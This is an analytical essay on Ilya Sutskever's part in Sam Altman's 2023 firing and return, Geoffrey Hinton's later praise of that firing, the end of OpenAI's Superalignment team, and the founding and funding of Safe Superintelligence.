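With so many employees signing the letter, the directors could not count on having a company to govern if they held out. However, the signatures are not proof that almost everyone at OpenAI thought Altman was honest, or at least indispensable. Signing carried little risk once Microsoft had guaranteed the jobs, and refusing would have been awkward when nearly everyone else had signed. Many employees also had shares or similar interests that would lose value if OpenAI broke up. Even Murati, the first to sign, had her own complaints about Altman.

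Sutskever's signature was the strangest because he was one of the directors whom the letter called incompetent and told to resign. The letter's complaint about missing evidence is also hard to reconcile with his own memo. He must have known that a case against Altman existed, whatever its quality, and that the staff had not seen it. He might have signed because he wanted Altman back and was willing to put his name to the rest of the letter.

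### What Sutskever said he regretted

Sutskever's post on X appeared the same Monday. It has three sentences, and each of them is narrower than the headlines about it.

The first sentence of Sutskever's post is the famous one: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He admitted personal responsibility by regretting his participation, but he described the actions as the board's. His wording gives little hint that he had started the conversation with Toner, written the memo and told Altman the news. He also didn't say which actions he meant. By Monday the directors had dismissed Altman, demoted Brockman, replaced Murati with Shear, refused to reverse themselves and talked to Anthropic, though the public did not know all of this. Nearly everyone took "actions" to mean the firing, which it surely includes, but Sutskever did not write that removing Altman was wrong.

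He went on, "I never intended to harm OpenAI." He thereby conceded that harm had been done, or was close. He mentioned harm only to OpenAI and did not apologise to Altman.

Sutskever ended his statement by saying that he loved everything "we've built together" and would do "everything I can to reunite the company". He did not explicitly call for Altman's return, but he had no need to, because signing the staff letter committed him to it and the company could no longer realistically be reunited without Altman.

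Sutskever thus took back his support for what the board had done. On Friday he had defended the firing as the board's duty to the mission, which is hard to reconcile with deep regret. But he did not withdraw the charges. He didn't write that Altman had been honest with the directors, that he had misjudged Altman, or that Murati's information was false. He also didn't disown the memo's opening accusation when Molo read it to him in 2025.

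Sutskever did not mention safety in the post, which is weak evidence that the charges against Altman had mainly been about lying and management. If Sutskever had come to believe that OpenAI was safer than he had feared, this was an obvious place to say so, and if he still thought that Altman was dangerous, promising to reunite the company would look reckless. The evidence is weak because the post is only a few lines long and he was writing to calm people down, which reopening the argument about AGI would not have done.

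Others speculated about the reason for the firing. On the following Thursday the investor Marc Andreessen, who usually ridicules fears about AI, asked on X, "what did Ilya see?" Musk replied that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam". Reuters reported that day that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about an AI discovery they thought could threaten humanity. OpenAI acknowledged to its staff a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve basic mathematical problems. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*, treated the question as unresolved, which was reasonable at the time. The sworn evidence that has come out since does not support the theory that a frightening discovery led to the firing, and Sutskever's doubts about Altman began long before that autumn.

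### Altman's return

Before Altman could return, at least two of the three independent directors had to change their position, as Sutskever had. With Altman and Brockman gone from the board, those three held a majority without Sutskever. They could have outvoted him on Monday and kept Shear, and Altman did not return until two days later.

On Wednesday 22 November Altman returned as chief executive, under a reconstituted board that no longer included Toner and McCauley. Piedmont Exedra reported that Sutskever had voted for the reinstatement, so he did what he could with his vote to keep the promise in his post. That day he wrote on X, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am."

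Sutskever's happiness suggests that he had not merely given in to pressure. A director who gives up an important principle under threat doesn't usually say that language cannot express his joy. Sutskever did have a good reason to sound delighted, because he had to go on working with Altman, whom he had fired. But his relief was probably real, since the company he loved had come close to losing nearly all its staff.

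### What he meant by "Hail Mary"

Sutskever gave his fullest public explanation on 11 May 2026, in about an hour of testimony. Reporters disagreed about which decision he was explaining in two of his phrases.

Sutskever used the phrase "a Hail Mary", the American football term for a long, desperate throw at the end of a game, but reports place it in different contexts. Piedmont Exedra reports that he said it after a lawyer asked why he had reversed himself. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* also applies it to his call for Altman's reinstatement, and quotes him as saying, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Wang, reporting for a San Francisco television station, places it in an account of the firing and of Sutskever's year of worry about Altman.

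Sutskever was almost certainly describing his reversal, rather than the firing, as a Hail Mary. Wang wrote only that he had used the term for "the situation", without giving the question he was answering, and her report's headline wrongly counted Nadella among those who helped to oust Altman. The term, which means a desperate last attempt, also fits the reversal much better than the firing, which Sutskever had wanted for a year and expected the staff to take calmly. By Monday he was trying to save a company that seemed to be collapsing, with little time and no assurance that the other directors would follow him.

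The other phrase is harder to link to a particular decision. Sutskever told the court, "I felt a great deal of ownership of OpenAI." He said he had put his life into it, "and I didn't want it to be destroyed". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* puts these last words in its headline, as though he had fired Altman to save OpenAI. The article quotes them in a passage about how dejected he seemed at no longer being part of the company, and doesn't connect them with either decision. Wang took them as an explanation of the firing.

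If that were correct, Sutskever would have been claiming that Altman's leadership was about to ruin OpenAI, which goes well beyond the known parts of his memo. He was more likely explaining the reversal. Piedmont Exedra, Observer, and Ortutay and O'Brien all report him saying that after the firing he feared OpenAI would be destroyed, and Ortutay and O'Brien add that this was why he signed the staff letter. He could have been speaking more generally about his attachment to OpenAI, so this attribution is less certain than the one for "Hail Mary".

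### Why he changed his mind

Sutskever says he reversed himself because he feared that the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. He said this two and a half years later, while he had a large financial interest in the company, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably. But his account fits what he wrote that Monday about harm to OpenAI and reuniting it, and it fits his opposition to Toner's remark. Murati, who had no reason to protect him, judged the danger the same way. The danger was also real enough. Some of the signatories may have been bluffing, but no director could have found out how many without risking the company.

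In the deposition, a lawyer, Molo, had also asked Sutskever why the board had given way. Sutskever asked whether he meant the board's reasons or "why I supported this", and Molo said he would begin with the board's. The transcript posted online then skips more than a hundred pages, so it contains neither the answer nor any follow-up about Sutskever's own reasons.

His surprise at the staff's reaction explains why the fear came so suddenly. He said under oath that he had expected them to have no strong feelings, and he avoided the news for part of the weekend. If he had foreseen a revolt, he could have decided beforehand how much damage he was willing to accept. He seems not to have considered this until the executives, and then most of the company, raised it with him. On this view, his estimate of the damage from firing Altman changed between Friday and Monday, but his opinion of Altman need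 not have changed.

Press accounts at the time also said he yielded to pressure from colleagues, and that very likely played some part. Brockman, who told the court that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip", had just resigned over what Sutskever had done. Murati, whose word Sutskever had relied on for the memo, was now working for Altman's return. But in the testimony that reporters quoted, Sutskever spoke of the danger to the company and did not credit any one person with changing his mind. His colleagues' appeals may have mattered mostly because they made that danger obvious to him.

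Sutskever has since criticised how the board removed Altman. He told Eddy that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters, and WIRED reported that at the trial he also criticised the board's legal advice. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand information should prompt further investigation. These are good reasons for regret, but they read like lessons he drew afterwards. When Eddy asked him about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view. Nothing suggests that he had found a flaw in the memo by Monday 20 November.

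Molo also asked whether Sutskever had been worried, on the Saturday after the firing, about losing his equity in OpenAI. Sutskever replied, "I was not concerned." Molo then asked what he had thought the equity was worth, and Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure.

Sutskever's vote to fire a popular chief executive is weaker evidence than it looks that he didn't care mainly about his shares, because he expected the staff to take the news calmly and may not have thought he was risking anything. By Monday the risk was plain, and everything that threatened OpenAI also threatened his stake. Concern for the company and concern for his shares would both have led him to write the post and sign the letter, so his behaviour doesn't show which motivated him. In support of his denial that it was money, he made it under oath, no witness seems to have contradicted it, and his attachment to OpenAI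 is enough to explain what he did.

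## Hinton's remark and the record behind it

Hinton brought up Altman's firing unprompted on 8 October 2024, in his opening remarks at a virtual press conference that the University of Toronto had arranged to mark his Nobel Prize. He spoke from California, where the call about the prize had come at one in the morning, and told reporters he was "still slightly in shock", according to BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. He was staying in a cheap hotel with no internet and thought he would have to cancel that day's MRI scan, as he explained in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics*.

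Hinton spent most of his opening remarks thanking people. He named two mentors, David Rumelhart and Terrence Sejnowski, then turned to his students, who he said had "gone on to do great things". Hetzner (2024) reported in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud* that Hinton had been speaking for barely more than a minute when he said, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He added, "And I think I better leave it there."

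The University of Toronto left the line out of its write-up. It quoted Hinton's thanks to his students up to "great things", then moved on to his thanks to Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two other pioneers of neural networks. A university celebrating a prize had no reason to publicize an attack on OpenAI, but anyone who read only its account would have missed the remark.

When reporters asked him to elaborate, Hinton said that OpenAI had set out to develop AGI and ensure that it was safe. Over time, he said, Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", which he thought was unfortunate. ABC News reported OpenAI's reply that it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that these "safely serve hundreds of millions of people each week". OpenAI was describing products already on sale, while Hinton was more worried about future systems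 that people might not be able to control. A company could have a good safety record with its current products and still neglect that risk.

Hinton then drove a rented car to Google's headquarters, where former colleagues opened champagne about an hour after the remark. Sutskever was among the guests, but ABC News did not report whether he had heard it or how he took it. The compliment was awkward because Hinton, his former supervisor, had praised him in front of the world's press for something Sutskever said he deeply regretted. The two remained friends, and Hinton said the following June that they still had lunch when Sutskever visited Toronto, where his parents live.

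### Was he joking?

Hinton's line about Altman may have been a tired man's joke that people have read too much into. He had slept for two hours, and when he said "I think I better leave it there", he sounded as if he knew he had been a little naughty. He also jokes a good deal in public. In 2026 he told an audience in New York that he had half expected to wake up and find that the Nobel Prize was a dream, with the one consolation that Donald Trump wasn't president, and that he would have given up the prize for that (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

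Hinton phrased the remark as a joke, but he seems to have meant it. When reporters gave him the chance to laugh it off, he gave a serious reason. He had also said something very similar four months earlier, on 14 June 2024, in a history interview for the University of Edinburgh, where he had been a graduate student. He was listing what his best students had done, and he credited Sutskever with AlexNet and with sequence-to-sequence models, which became important in machine translation. His next sentence was "Ilya was the person who fired Sam Altman." Then he moved on to his own time at Google.

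In June, Hinton listed the firing among his students' achievements, but he did not say he was proud of it, and the interviewer didn't ask. He listed it the same way in October, when the Nobel Prize gave him a far larger audience. In a call just after he heard the news of the prize, he said he hoped it might make people take his fears more seriously, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*. At the press conference, he also said that governments should force large companies to provide the computing power that safety researchers need.

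### How accurate he was

The remark accurately describes what happened in November 2023 but leaves out nearly everything awkward. Sutskever was one of four directors who voted to fire Altman, he publicly regretted it three days later, and Altman was back within the week. Hetzner mentioned both the regret and the return in his article the morning after Hinton's remark. Both were common knowledge in the industry, so Hinton can hardly have missed them. He was taking pride in a firing that had failed and that Sutskever, whom he was praising, had helped to reverse.

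His explanation is harder to check because it can mean two things. Hinton may have meant that Sutskever fired Altman *because* Altman cared more about profits than safety. Or he may have meant only that Altman did care more about profits, so it was good that somebody fired him, whatever the reason. His words fit the second reading somewhat better, though many people will have taken them the first way. He was describing Altman, not the board, and he said this had "turned out" over time, which is an odd way to describe what the directors already knew when they voted.

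Much of the public case against Altman on safety dated from after the firing. Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their Superalignment team. Hetzner noted that a departed leader of the safety team had accused Altman of depriving it of resources, and that many researchers working on the control of AGI had been leaving. OpenAI had also just raised $6bn, BetaKit reported, and reportedly planned to turn the non-profit into a for-profit benefit company and give Altman equity. The funding and the planned restructuring made "profits" the obvious criticism of Altman in October 2024.

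Not everything OpenAI did that autumn supported Hinton. In September, three weeks before he spoke, it set up a safety oversight committee that did not include Altman, who had announced a few months earlier that he would lead such a body himself. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it and that Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, would be a member. Still, the change was apparently a response to concerns about conflicts of interest, so it rather supports Hinton's complaint about the earlier arrangement.

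If Hinton meant that safety was the reason for the vote, he was contradicting most of what the people involved had said by then. The board had complained about Altman's candour, and both Emmett Shear and the WilmerHale review had suggested that safety was not the reason. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the directors had also expected the firing to ease internal management problems, which is very different from taking a stand against profit.

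Hinton's safety explanation had a basis in earlier reporting. Within hours of the firing, the technology publication The Information reported that it "followed internal arguments among employees" over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Tsai (2023) reproduced the passage on his blog the same day. The sources were anonymous, and the firing could have followed the arguments without resulting from them. But someone who knew that Sutskever worried about superintelligence would have found the report easy to believe, and the memo giving his actual complaints was still secret.

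The testimony of 2025 and 2026 supports Hinton's low opinion of Altman but weakens the idea that Sutskever wanted Altman gone because of safety. Murati's sworn account of Altman and the safety review, which Harrison Dupré reported in May 2026, is better support for a low opinion of Altman than most of what Hinton could have cited in 2024. But the known parts of Sutskever's memo are mainly about lying and bad management.

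Altman answered the charge about profits at the trial by arguing that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, Axios reported. His argument has some merit, because a laboratory that can't afford to train the most capable models can't study their dangers at first hand. But it only concerns raising money, so it doesn't address the complaint from OpenAI's former safety leader that too little of what the company had was reaching his team.

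### Judging from outside

In June 2025, Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, asked Hinton why Sutskever had left OpenAI (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Hinton thought it was because of safety concerns, but said that Sutskever doesn't talk to him about what went on there, "so I have no inside information about that". He based this on what he knew of Sutskever, who he said was "genuinely concerned with safety".

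This is an inference from character, and Hinton may well have reached his view of the firing the same way. It is a sensible guess about why a safety researcher left, but a much less safe one about the vote. Someone can worry about superintelligence for years and still want to fire his boss for lying, which seems to be roughly what Sutskever did.

Bartlett then suggested that if Sutskever was a good man and had left, that might reveal something about Altman. Hinton agreed that it gave "some reason to believe that there's a problem there". The argument becomes circular if it is given too much weight, because Sutskever's departure counts against Altman only if he left over safety, and Hinton's evidence that he did is that Sutskever is the sort of person who would.

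Hinton said that Sutskever had a good moral compass. When Bartlett asked whether Altman had one too, Hinton was more careful than he had been on the day of the prize: "I don't know Sam, so I don't want to comment on that." But he went on to say that some years earlier Altman had made statements that amounted to saying AI would probably kill everyone, and was now saying that people needn't worry too much. Hinton suspected that money was behind the change. When Bartlett asked whether it was money or power, Hinton replied, "I shouldn't have said money," and settled on some combination of the two.

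Hinton also recalled that OpenAI had indicated it would spend a significant fraction of its computing power on safety research and had then reduced that fraction, though he admitted he didn't know the precise details. This is still the best evidence he offered, because it concerns what the company did and other people can check it. The change in Altman's tone is weaker evidence, because Altman may have become less worried, and a chief executive speaking to customers and regulators has reasons besides greed to sound calm.

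Hinton, like any outsider, could judge a company on its public conduct without knowing Altman personally. But that conduct doesn't show why four directors voted as they did in a private meeting. Hinton's closeness to Sutskever gives his opinion on that question less authority than people might assume, because by his own account the two don't discuss it.

In October 2025 Hinton went along with a harsher judgement. The comedian Jon Stewart suggested to him that the heads of the big technology companies each want to rule the world, and that Altman, like Mark Zuckerberg, had no ideology and "just wants to be the guy". Hinton replied that there was, sadly, "quite a lot of truth" in this, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Stewart had supplied the words and was talking about several people, so Hinton's reply shouldn't be treated as a considered verdict on Altman. But it fits the correction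 Hinton had made in June, from money to a mixture of money and power.

### Silence on the regret

Hinton does not seem to have addressed Sutskever's regret in public. In June and October 2024 he mentioned the firing but not what came after it. When he and Bartlett discussed Sutskever, they covered his departure, his character and his new company, but neither mentioned the vote. If Hinton commented in November 2023, when the firing happened, his comments attracted little notice.

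Hinton called Sutskever probably the most important person behind the early versions of ChatGPT. He thought Sutskever believed that AI could be made safe, but said Sutskever wouldn't tell him how. Many of the investors who had given Safe Superintelligence billions of dollars didn't know either. Hinton considered their faith in Sutskever reasonable, but he cited AlexNet and GPT-2, which are evidence that Sutskever can build powerful AI but not that he can make it safe.

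Hinton may have stayed silent because he thinks the vote was right and Sutskever gave way under pressure, because he doesn't want to embarrass a friend by picking over his statements, or because interviewers haven't asked. He distinguishes between feeling guilty about his own career and being sad about where it has led, but he doesn't seem to have applied this distinction to Sutskever. His praise therefore doesn't show what Sutskever regretted.

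Hinton seems to have kept out of the 2026 trial too. Taking sides would have been hard for him. According to Axios, Musk presented himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, a position close to Hinton's own complaint about the company. But Hinton had told Bartlett that Musk "has no moral compass". Within two weeks of the verdict, Hinton criticised the race between AI companies in a talk in New York, and Lichtenberg's long report of the talk doesn't mention the case.

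### Kinder to Google

Hinton went to a party at Google about an hour after criticising OpenAI, and it is fair to ask whether he treats the two companies alike. Google bought his company at auction and then employed him half-time for ten years. He told Bartlett that he had sold himself to a big company because he needed several million dollars to make sure his son, who has learning difficulties, would never end up on the street.

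Hinton judges Google more favorably than OpenAI. He told both Bartlett and Stewart that Google had behaved responsibly by not releasing the chatbots it had before ChatGPT came out. He said OpenAI had no reputation to damage and "could afford to take the gamble", but also that Google had possibly been worried about its own reputation. When Bartlett mentioned the threat that chatbots posed to Google's search business, Hinton agreed only that people were talking about it now. Protecting a brand or a search engine is a commercial motive. Hinton credits Google for its caution regardless of its motives, while he holds Altman's motives against him.

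Hinton defends what Google did before ChatGPT, but not everything it has done since. In the same conversation with Bartlett, he criticised YouTube, which Google owns, for showing people more and more extreme material because it brings in clicks, and said that it needed regulation. He also said that people who work for a big company censor themselves, and that saying things that would damage it "just feels wrong to me". He may still have felt this way after leaving Google. His loyalty makes him a poor judge between Google and OpenAI, but what he said about Altman could still be true.

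Hinton has also praised at least one other AI company. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, so Hinton evidently doesn't think that making money from AI rules out taking its dangers seriously. Part of his complaint about Altman in 2025 was that Altman had stopped giving such warnings. Hinton seems to give companies a fair amount of credit for speaking openly about risk, although doing so is much easier than slowing down.

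### From one executive to the whole industry

Hinton's remark about Altman was one of his many public interventions. He had supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Hetzner called the first of its kind in the United States. Influential investors, including Marc Andreessen, lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the month before the Nobel announcement. Hinton later spoke out against OpenAI's plans to move away from non-profit control, and in October 2025 he joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

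His warnings have meanwhile become less about individuals and more about incentives. In April 2025 he complained that the big companies were "lobbying to get less AI regulation" when there was already hardly any (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He put the chance that AI takes over at 10% to 20%, which he called a wild guess. In June he told Bartlett that companies are legally required to try to maximise profits, that this is "not what you want from the people developing this stuff", and that governments must therefore force them to spend on safety.

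In 2023, OpenAI's board was supposed to put the mission ahead of the investors. Someone who distrusts profit-seeking companies has good reason to value a board like that and to be pleased when it acts, even if firing one chief executive looks like a weak remedy for bad incentives. A successor would have faced the same rivals and the same need for money. Valuing such a board would also explain why Hinton objected to OpenAI's restructuring. But the board's decision lasted only a few days, so the firing he praised is also the best-known example of how little control such a board may have in practice.

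The call for a prohibition is harder to reconcile with his other statements. He told Bartlett that nobody was going to stop AI development, because it is "too good for too many things", and he told Stewart much the same in the month he joined the call. A ban on superintelligence would still allow many useful systems, so he isn't flatly contradicting himself. He probably sees the call as a way to pressure governments and doesn't expect it to succeed soon.

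By 2026 Hinton sounded more pessimistic. At the New York summit in May, he said that competition between companies to make the smartest possible AI would probably produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". He said someone with stock options who wanted "to get to a trillion dollars quickly" would just build a huge computer and get on with it, whereas someone interested in the future of humanity might try many different approaches. He named no company in that passage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently come out of its court case valued at $852 billion and on course for one of the largest stock-market flotations in history.

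That November he went further in an interview with the *Guardian*, saying that AI could cause a large-scale accident within a year, such as a temporary blackout of electricity grids or financial systems (Williams, 2026, *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*). He also said that people might have been "better off never developing it", a phrase from the headline of TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. He still thought that AI could lead to a wonderful future.

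### What it cost him

Hinton probably risked little by making most of these statements. He was no longer on the staff of an AI company, so no employer could punish him for backing a bill or signing a letter. Even his resignation from Google was a smaller sacrifice than people tend to assume. He told Bartlett that he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety. Only the exact timing had to do with speaking freely, at a conference at MIT. A year earlier, he had also cited his age to the Edinburgh interviewer, saying he left "because I was old". His resignation is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it first appears, although he did use his freedom to give warnings, as he had said he would.

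Hinton's reputation has suffered somewhat. After the New York talk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that language models are not beings and that "Hinton should know better". Hinton has also had to keep telling people that the work that won him the Nobel Prize might end in disaster, which he told Bartlett "sort of takes the edge off it". A scientist who cared only about his legacy would probably talk more about medicine, although warning that an invention might end the world also makes it sound important.

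The clearest change Hinton has made in his private life is a response to a different danger, cyberattacks, which he thinks AI is making easier. He fears that one could bring down a bank, so he has split his own and his children's money among three Canadian banks. He described this as one of the few places where he had radically changed what he does. The inconvenience is small, but the change suggests that he believes at least some of his warnings enough to act on them.

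Saying he was proud of Altman's firing required even less of Hinton. If anyone stood to lose from the remark, it was Sutskever, who still had a financial interest in OpenAI and had signed the letter asking for Altman back.

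## What Sutskever said and did after Altman's return

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI when Altman returned but lost his board seat. Having told Altman of his firing, he now depended on Altman for a role at the company. According to a company blog post from that November, OpenAI was "discussing how he can continue his work". Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, attributes this post to Sutskever, but it refers to Sutskever as "he", so Altman probably wrote it.

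Sutskever said very little in public for the next six months. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, wrote that he had "barely been visible". He had ordinary reasons to stay quiet. WilmerHale's lawyers were reviewing the firing until March 2024, and he was one of their witnesses. He had also promised to help reunite the company, and almost anything he said about the vote would have restarted the argument. Some people nonetheless took his silence as a sign that he knew something frightening, and Andreessen's question, "What did Ilya see?", became a common refrain among people who follow AI.

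### A confident farewell

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced on X that he was leaving OpenAI. He called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote, "I'm confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Six months earlier he had written one memo against Altman and another against Brockman, and had accused Altman of setting Pachocki against him. Altman responded to the announcement by calling Sutskever "a guiding light of our field, and a dear friend".

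If Sutskever meant what he wrote, he can hardly have believed that OpenAI was becoming dangerous under Altman. He may not have meant it, since people who leave a company tend to be polite, and he owned a stake that would lose value if the public lost faith in OpenAI. Still, he could have thanked his colleagues without vouching for the safety of their future work.

Sutskever's farewell is easier to reconcile with his memo if his complaints were mainly about management. He could have thought Altman lied to executives and still expected OpenAI as a whole to build safe AGI. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because he later testified that misinformed executives get in the way of any grand goal, and OpenAI's goal was safe AGI.

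Sutskever mentioned a new project that was "very personally meaningful" to him, and in the 2025 deposition he similarly said he left because he had "a big new vision" that he thought would suit a new company better. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) says he instead cited a "breakdown in communications" with Altman. That article also blames the attempt to oust Altman on OpenAI's shareholders, who had no vote, so its account of Sutskever's departure deserves little trust. Hinton's guess that he left over safety could still be right, but Sutskever didn't give that reason in either of his own statements.

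### Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, quit within hours of him. He first announced it in two words, "I resigned." A few days later he explained on X that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

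When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had at the time to the problem of controlling superintelligence, which it aimed to solve in four years. OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months later, in May 2024, shortly after the team's two leaders left.

Other safety researchers also left OpenAI. Hetzner listed Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had resigned after losing confidence in the company, and William Saunders, who had left earlier that year. OpenAI had reportedly fired a third, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking information.

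Leike and Sutskever had led the same team and left on the same day, but Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety while Sutskever predicted that it would succeed. Leike's criticism is more informative than Sutskever's prediction, which was easy to make and which nobody could check. The criticism was awkward for Leike to make, and it included a specific complaint about computing power that the company could have answered with figures.

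That doesn't mean Leike cared more, since Sutskever had largely dropped out of sight after November 2023 and Leike may have handled most of the disputes over resources alone. At the trial in May 2026, WIRED reported, Sutskever said that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". That was much warmer than anything he said about the team in his farewell, though he still didn't accuse Altman of depriving it of resources.

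### A company with nothing to sell

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement described the company as the first "straight-shot" laboratory of its kind, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". "Straight-shot" means working directly towards superintelligence and selling nothing less capable along the way.

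The founders wanted to protect safety research from the things that usually interfere with it. A company that sells chatbots has to respond to its rivals' launches, which gives it a reason to cut testing short, and it has to use chips and staff to serve customers. A company without a product avoids both problems. Fortune (2024) quoted the founders' pledge that there would be "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

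OpenAI had tried to solve the same problem by putting a charity in charge of a business. SSI instead puts off commercial activity for as long as possible. Sutskever had good reason to doubt the older method, having seen a board with full legal authority lose to its own staff and a business partner in five days. But SSI's founding statement mentions no charity, no cap on investors' returns, and nobody with the power to remove Sutskever as he helped remove Altman. The protection seems to rest on his judgement and his investors' patience. The founders promised only to keep out "short-term" commercial pressure, and people who put billions into a company eventually want a return.

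They planned to make their AI more capable "as fast as possible", on the condition that safety "always remains ahead". They didn't explain how to measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) portrays Sutskever as wanting to limit OpenAI's models and prevent them from developing too fast. That portrayal fits poorly with his own company's plan to go as fast as it safely could.

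Investors were enthusiastic. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a forecast that also collects the company's funding history, puts the total at about $8bn in three rounds:

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn |
| April 2025 | $2bn | $32bn |
| July 2026 | $5bn, reportedly, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months while the company had no revenue. Articles from 2026 still give the April 2025 figure of $32bn, but SSI may be worth much more or less now. The chipmaker Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already invested by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

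In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. Sutskever turned Meta down, and Gross left to work there. In an early July message to staff and investors, included in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever said he was now chief executive. He wrote that he was flattered by the interest from would-be buyers, but "we are focused on seeing our work through".

### A change of mind about releasing AI

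In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, Sutskever still saw merit in the straight shot because it would keep SSI out of commercial competition that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates* quotes him as saying, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed", and he specified that this meant step by step and in advance. FutureSearch (2026) noted that he said even a straight shot would involve a "gradual release".

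His reason was that people can't really imagine very powerful AI from descriptions and have to see it. He expected that once AI visibly became powerful, the companies building it would grow much more worried about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. He also told Patel he thought a safe superintelligence should care about sentient life in general, and that this might be easier to achieve than an AI that cares about humans alone.

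This is a revision of the 2024 plan more than a reversal. The founders promised a single product but never said that everyone would get it on the same day. The original plan had a serious weakness as a safety plan, because a laboratory that works in secret until it has a superintelligence would discover many of its mistakes when they are most dangerous, and nobody outside would have had time to prepare. If it releases weaker versions first, people can find the faults while they are still fixable.

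Gradual release would bring back much of what SSI was set up to avoid, since the company would have to satisfy users, face comparison with rivals and set release dates. Altman had long defended OpenAI's releases with much the same argument as Sutskever's, that society should encounter powerful AI in stages. By late 2025, Sutskever had moved closer to Altman on at least one question that outsiders thought had divided them in 2023.

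He also told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger. He thought another age of research was starting. He expected that making existing kinds of model a hundred times larger would help but would not transform what they could do, and that something important would still be missing. SSI was working on it, but he wouldn't say what it was.

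### Ten times the computing power

Eight months later, on 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial" investment in SSI and access to its newest chips, which would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quoted SSI's explanation: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Nvidia did not say how much it was investing, but Verdict cited a Bloomberg report of $5bn.

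This doesn't contradict what he had told Patel, because he had doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough, and SSI wants to scale up a new one. Outsiders know little about the new method beyond his remark, quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, that it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

Nvidia said it had invested after getting rare access to this research. The investment is the closest thing to an outside assessment of SSI's work, but Nvidia sells chips and also gained a customer from Google, whose chips SSI had mostly used until then. Globes thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

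A month after the deal, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, an investor in SSI, said that the company was about to launch its first model, but no launch followed. Globes reported his prediction, along with an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. That claim is plausible, since the article lists large investors including Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia, but it isn't well supported, because the article doesn't say whose estimate it was.

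SSI had published no model, product or paper in its first 29 months, up to 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). The report put the chance of anything appearing before the end of the year at 5%. The company has around 50 employees. So far it has kept its promise not to chase the market, but outsiders would see much the same thing if its research were going badly.

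### Conviction, or one more competitor?

The main evidence that Sutskever founded SSI out of conviction is the alternatives he passed up. He could probably have had a senior research job at almost any AI company in 2024, but he founded one with safety in its name and no income, then refused to sell it to Meta. He had also chosen the riskier option earlier in his career when, according to WIRED, he turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, then a new charity.

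He has not had to live modestly for it, however. SSI's investors have valued the company very highly, and his OpenAI shares would make him rich even if SSI failed. He could afford to wait for revenue, which most founders can't.

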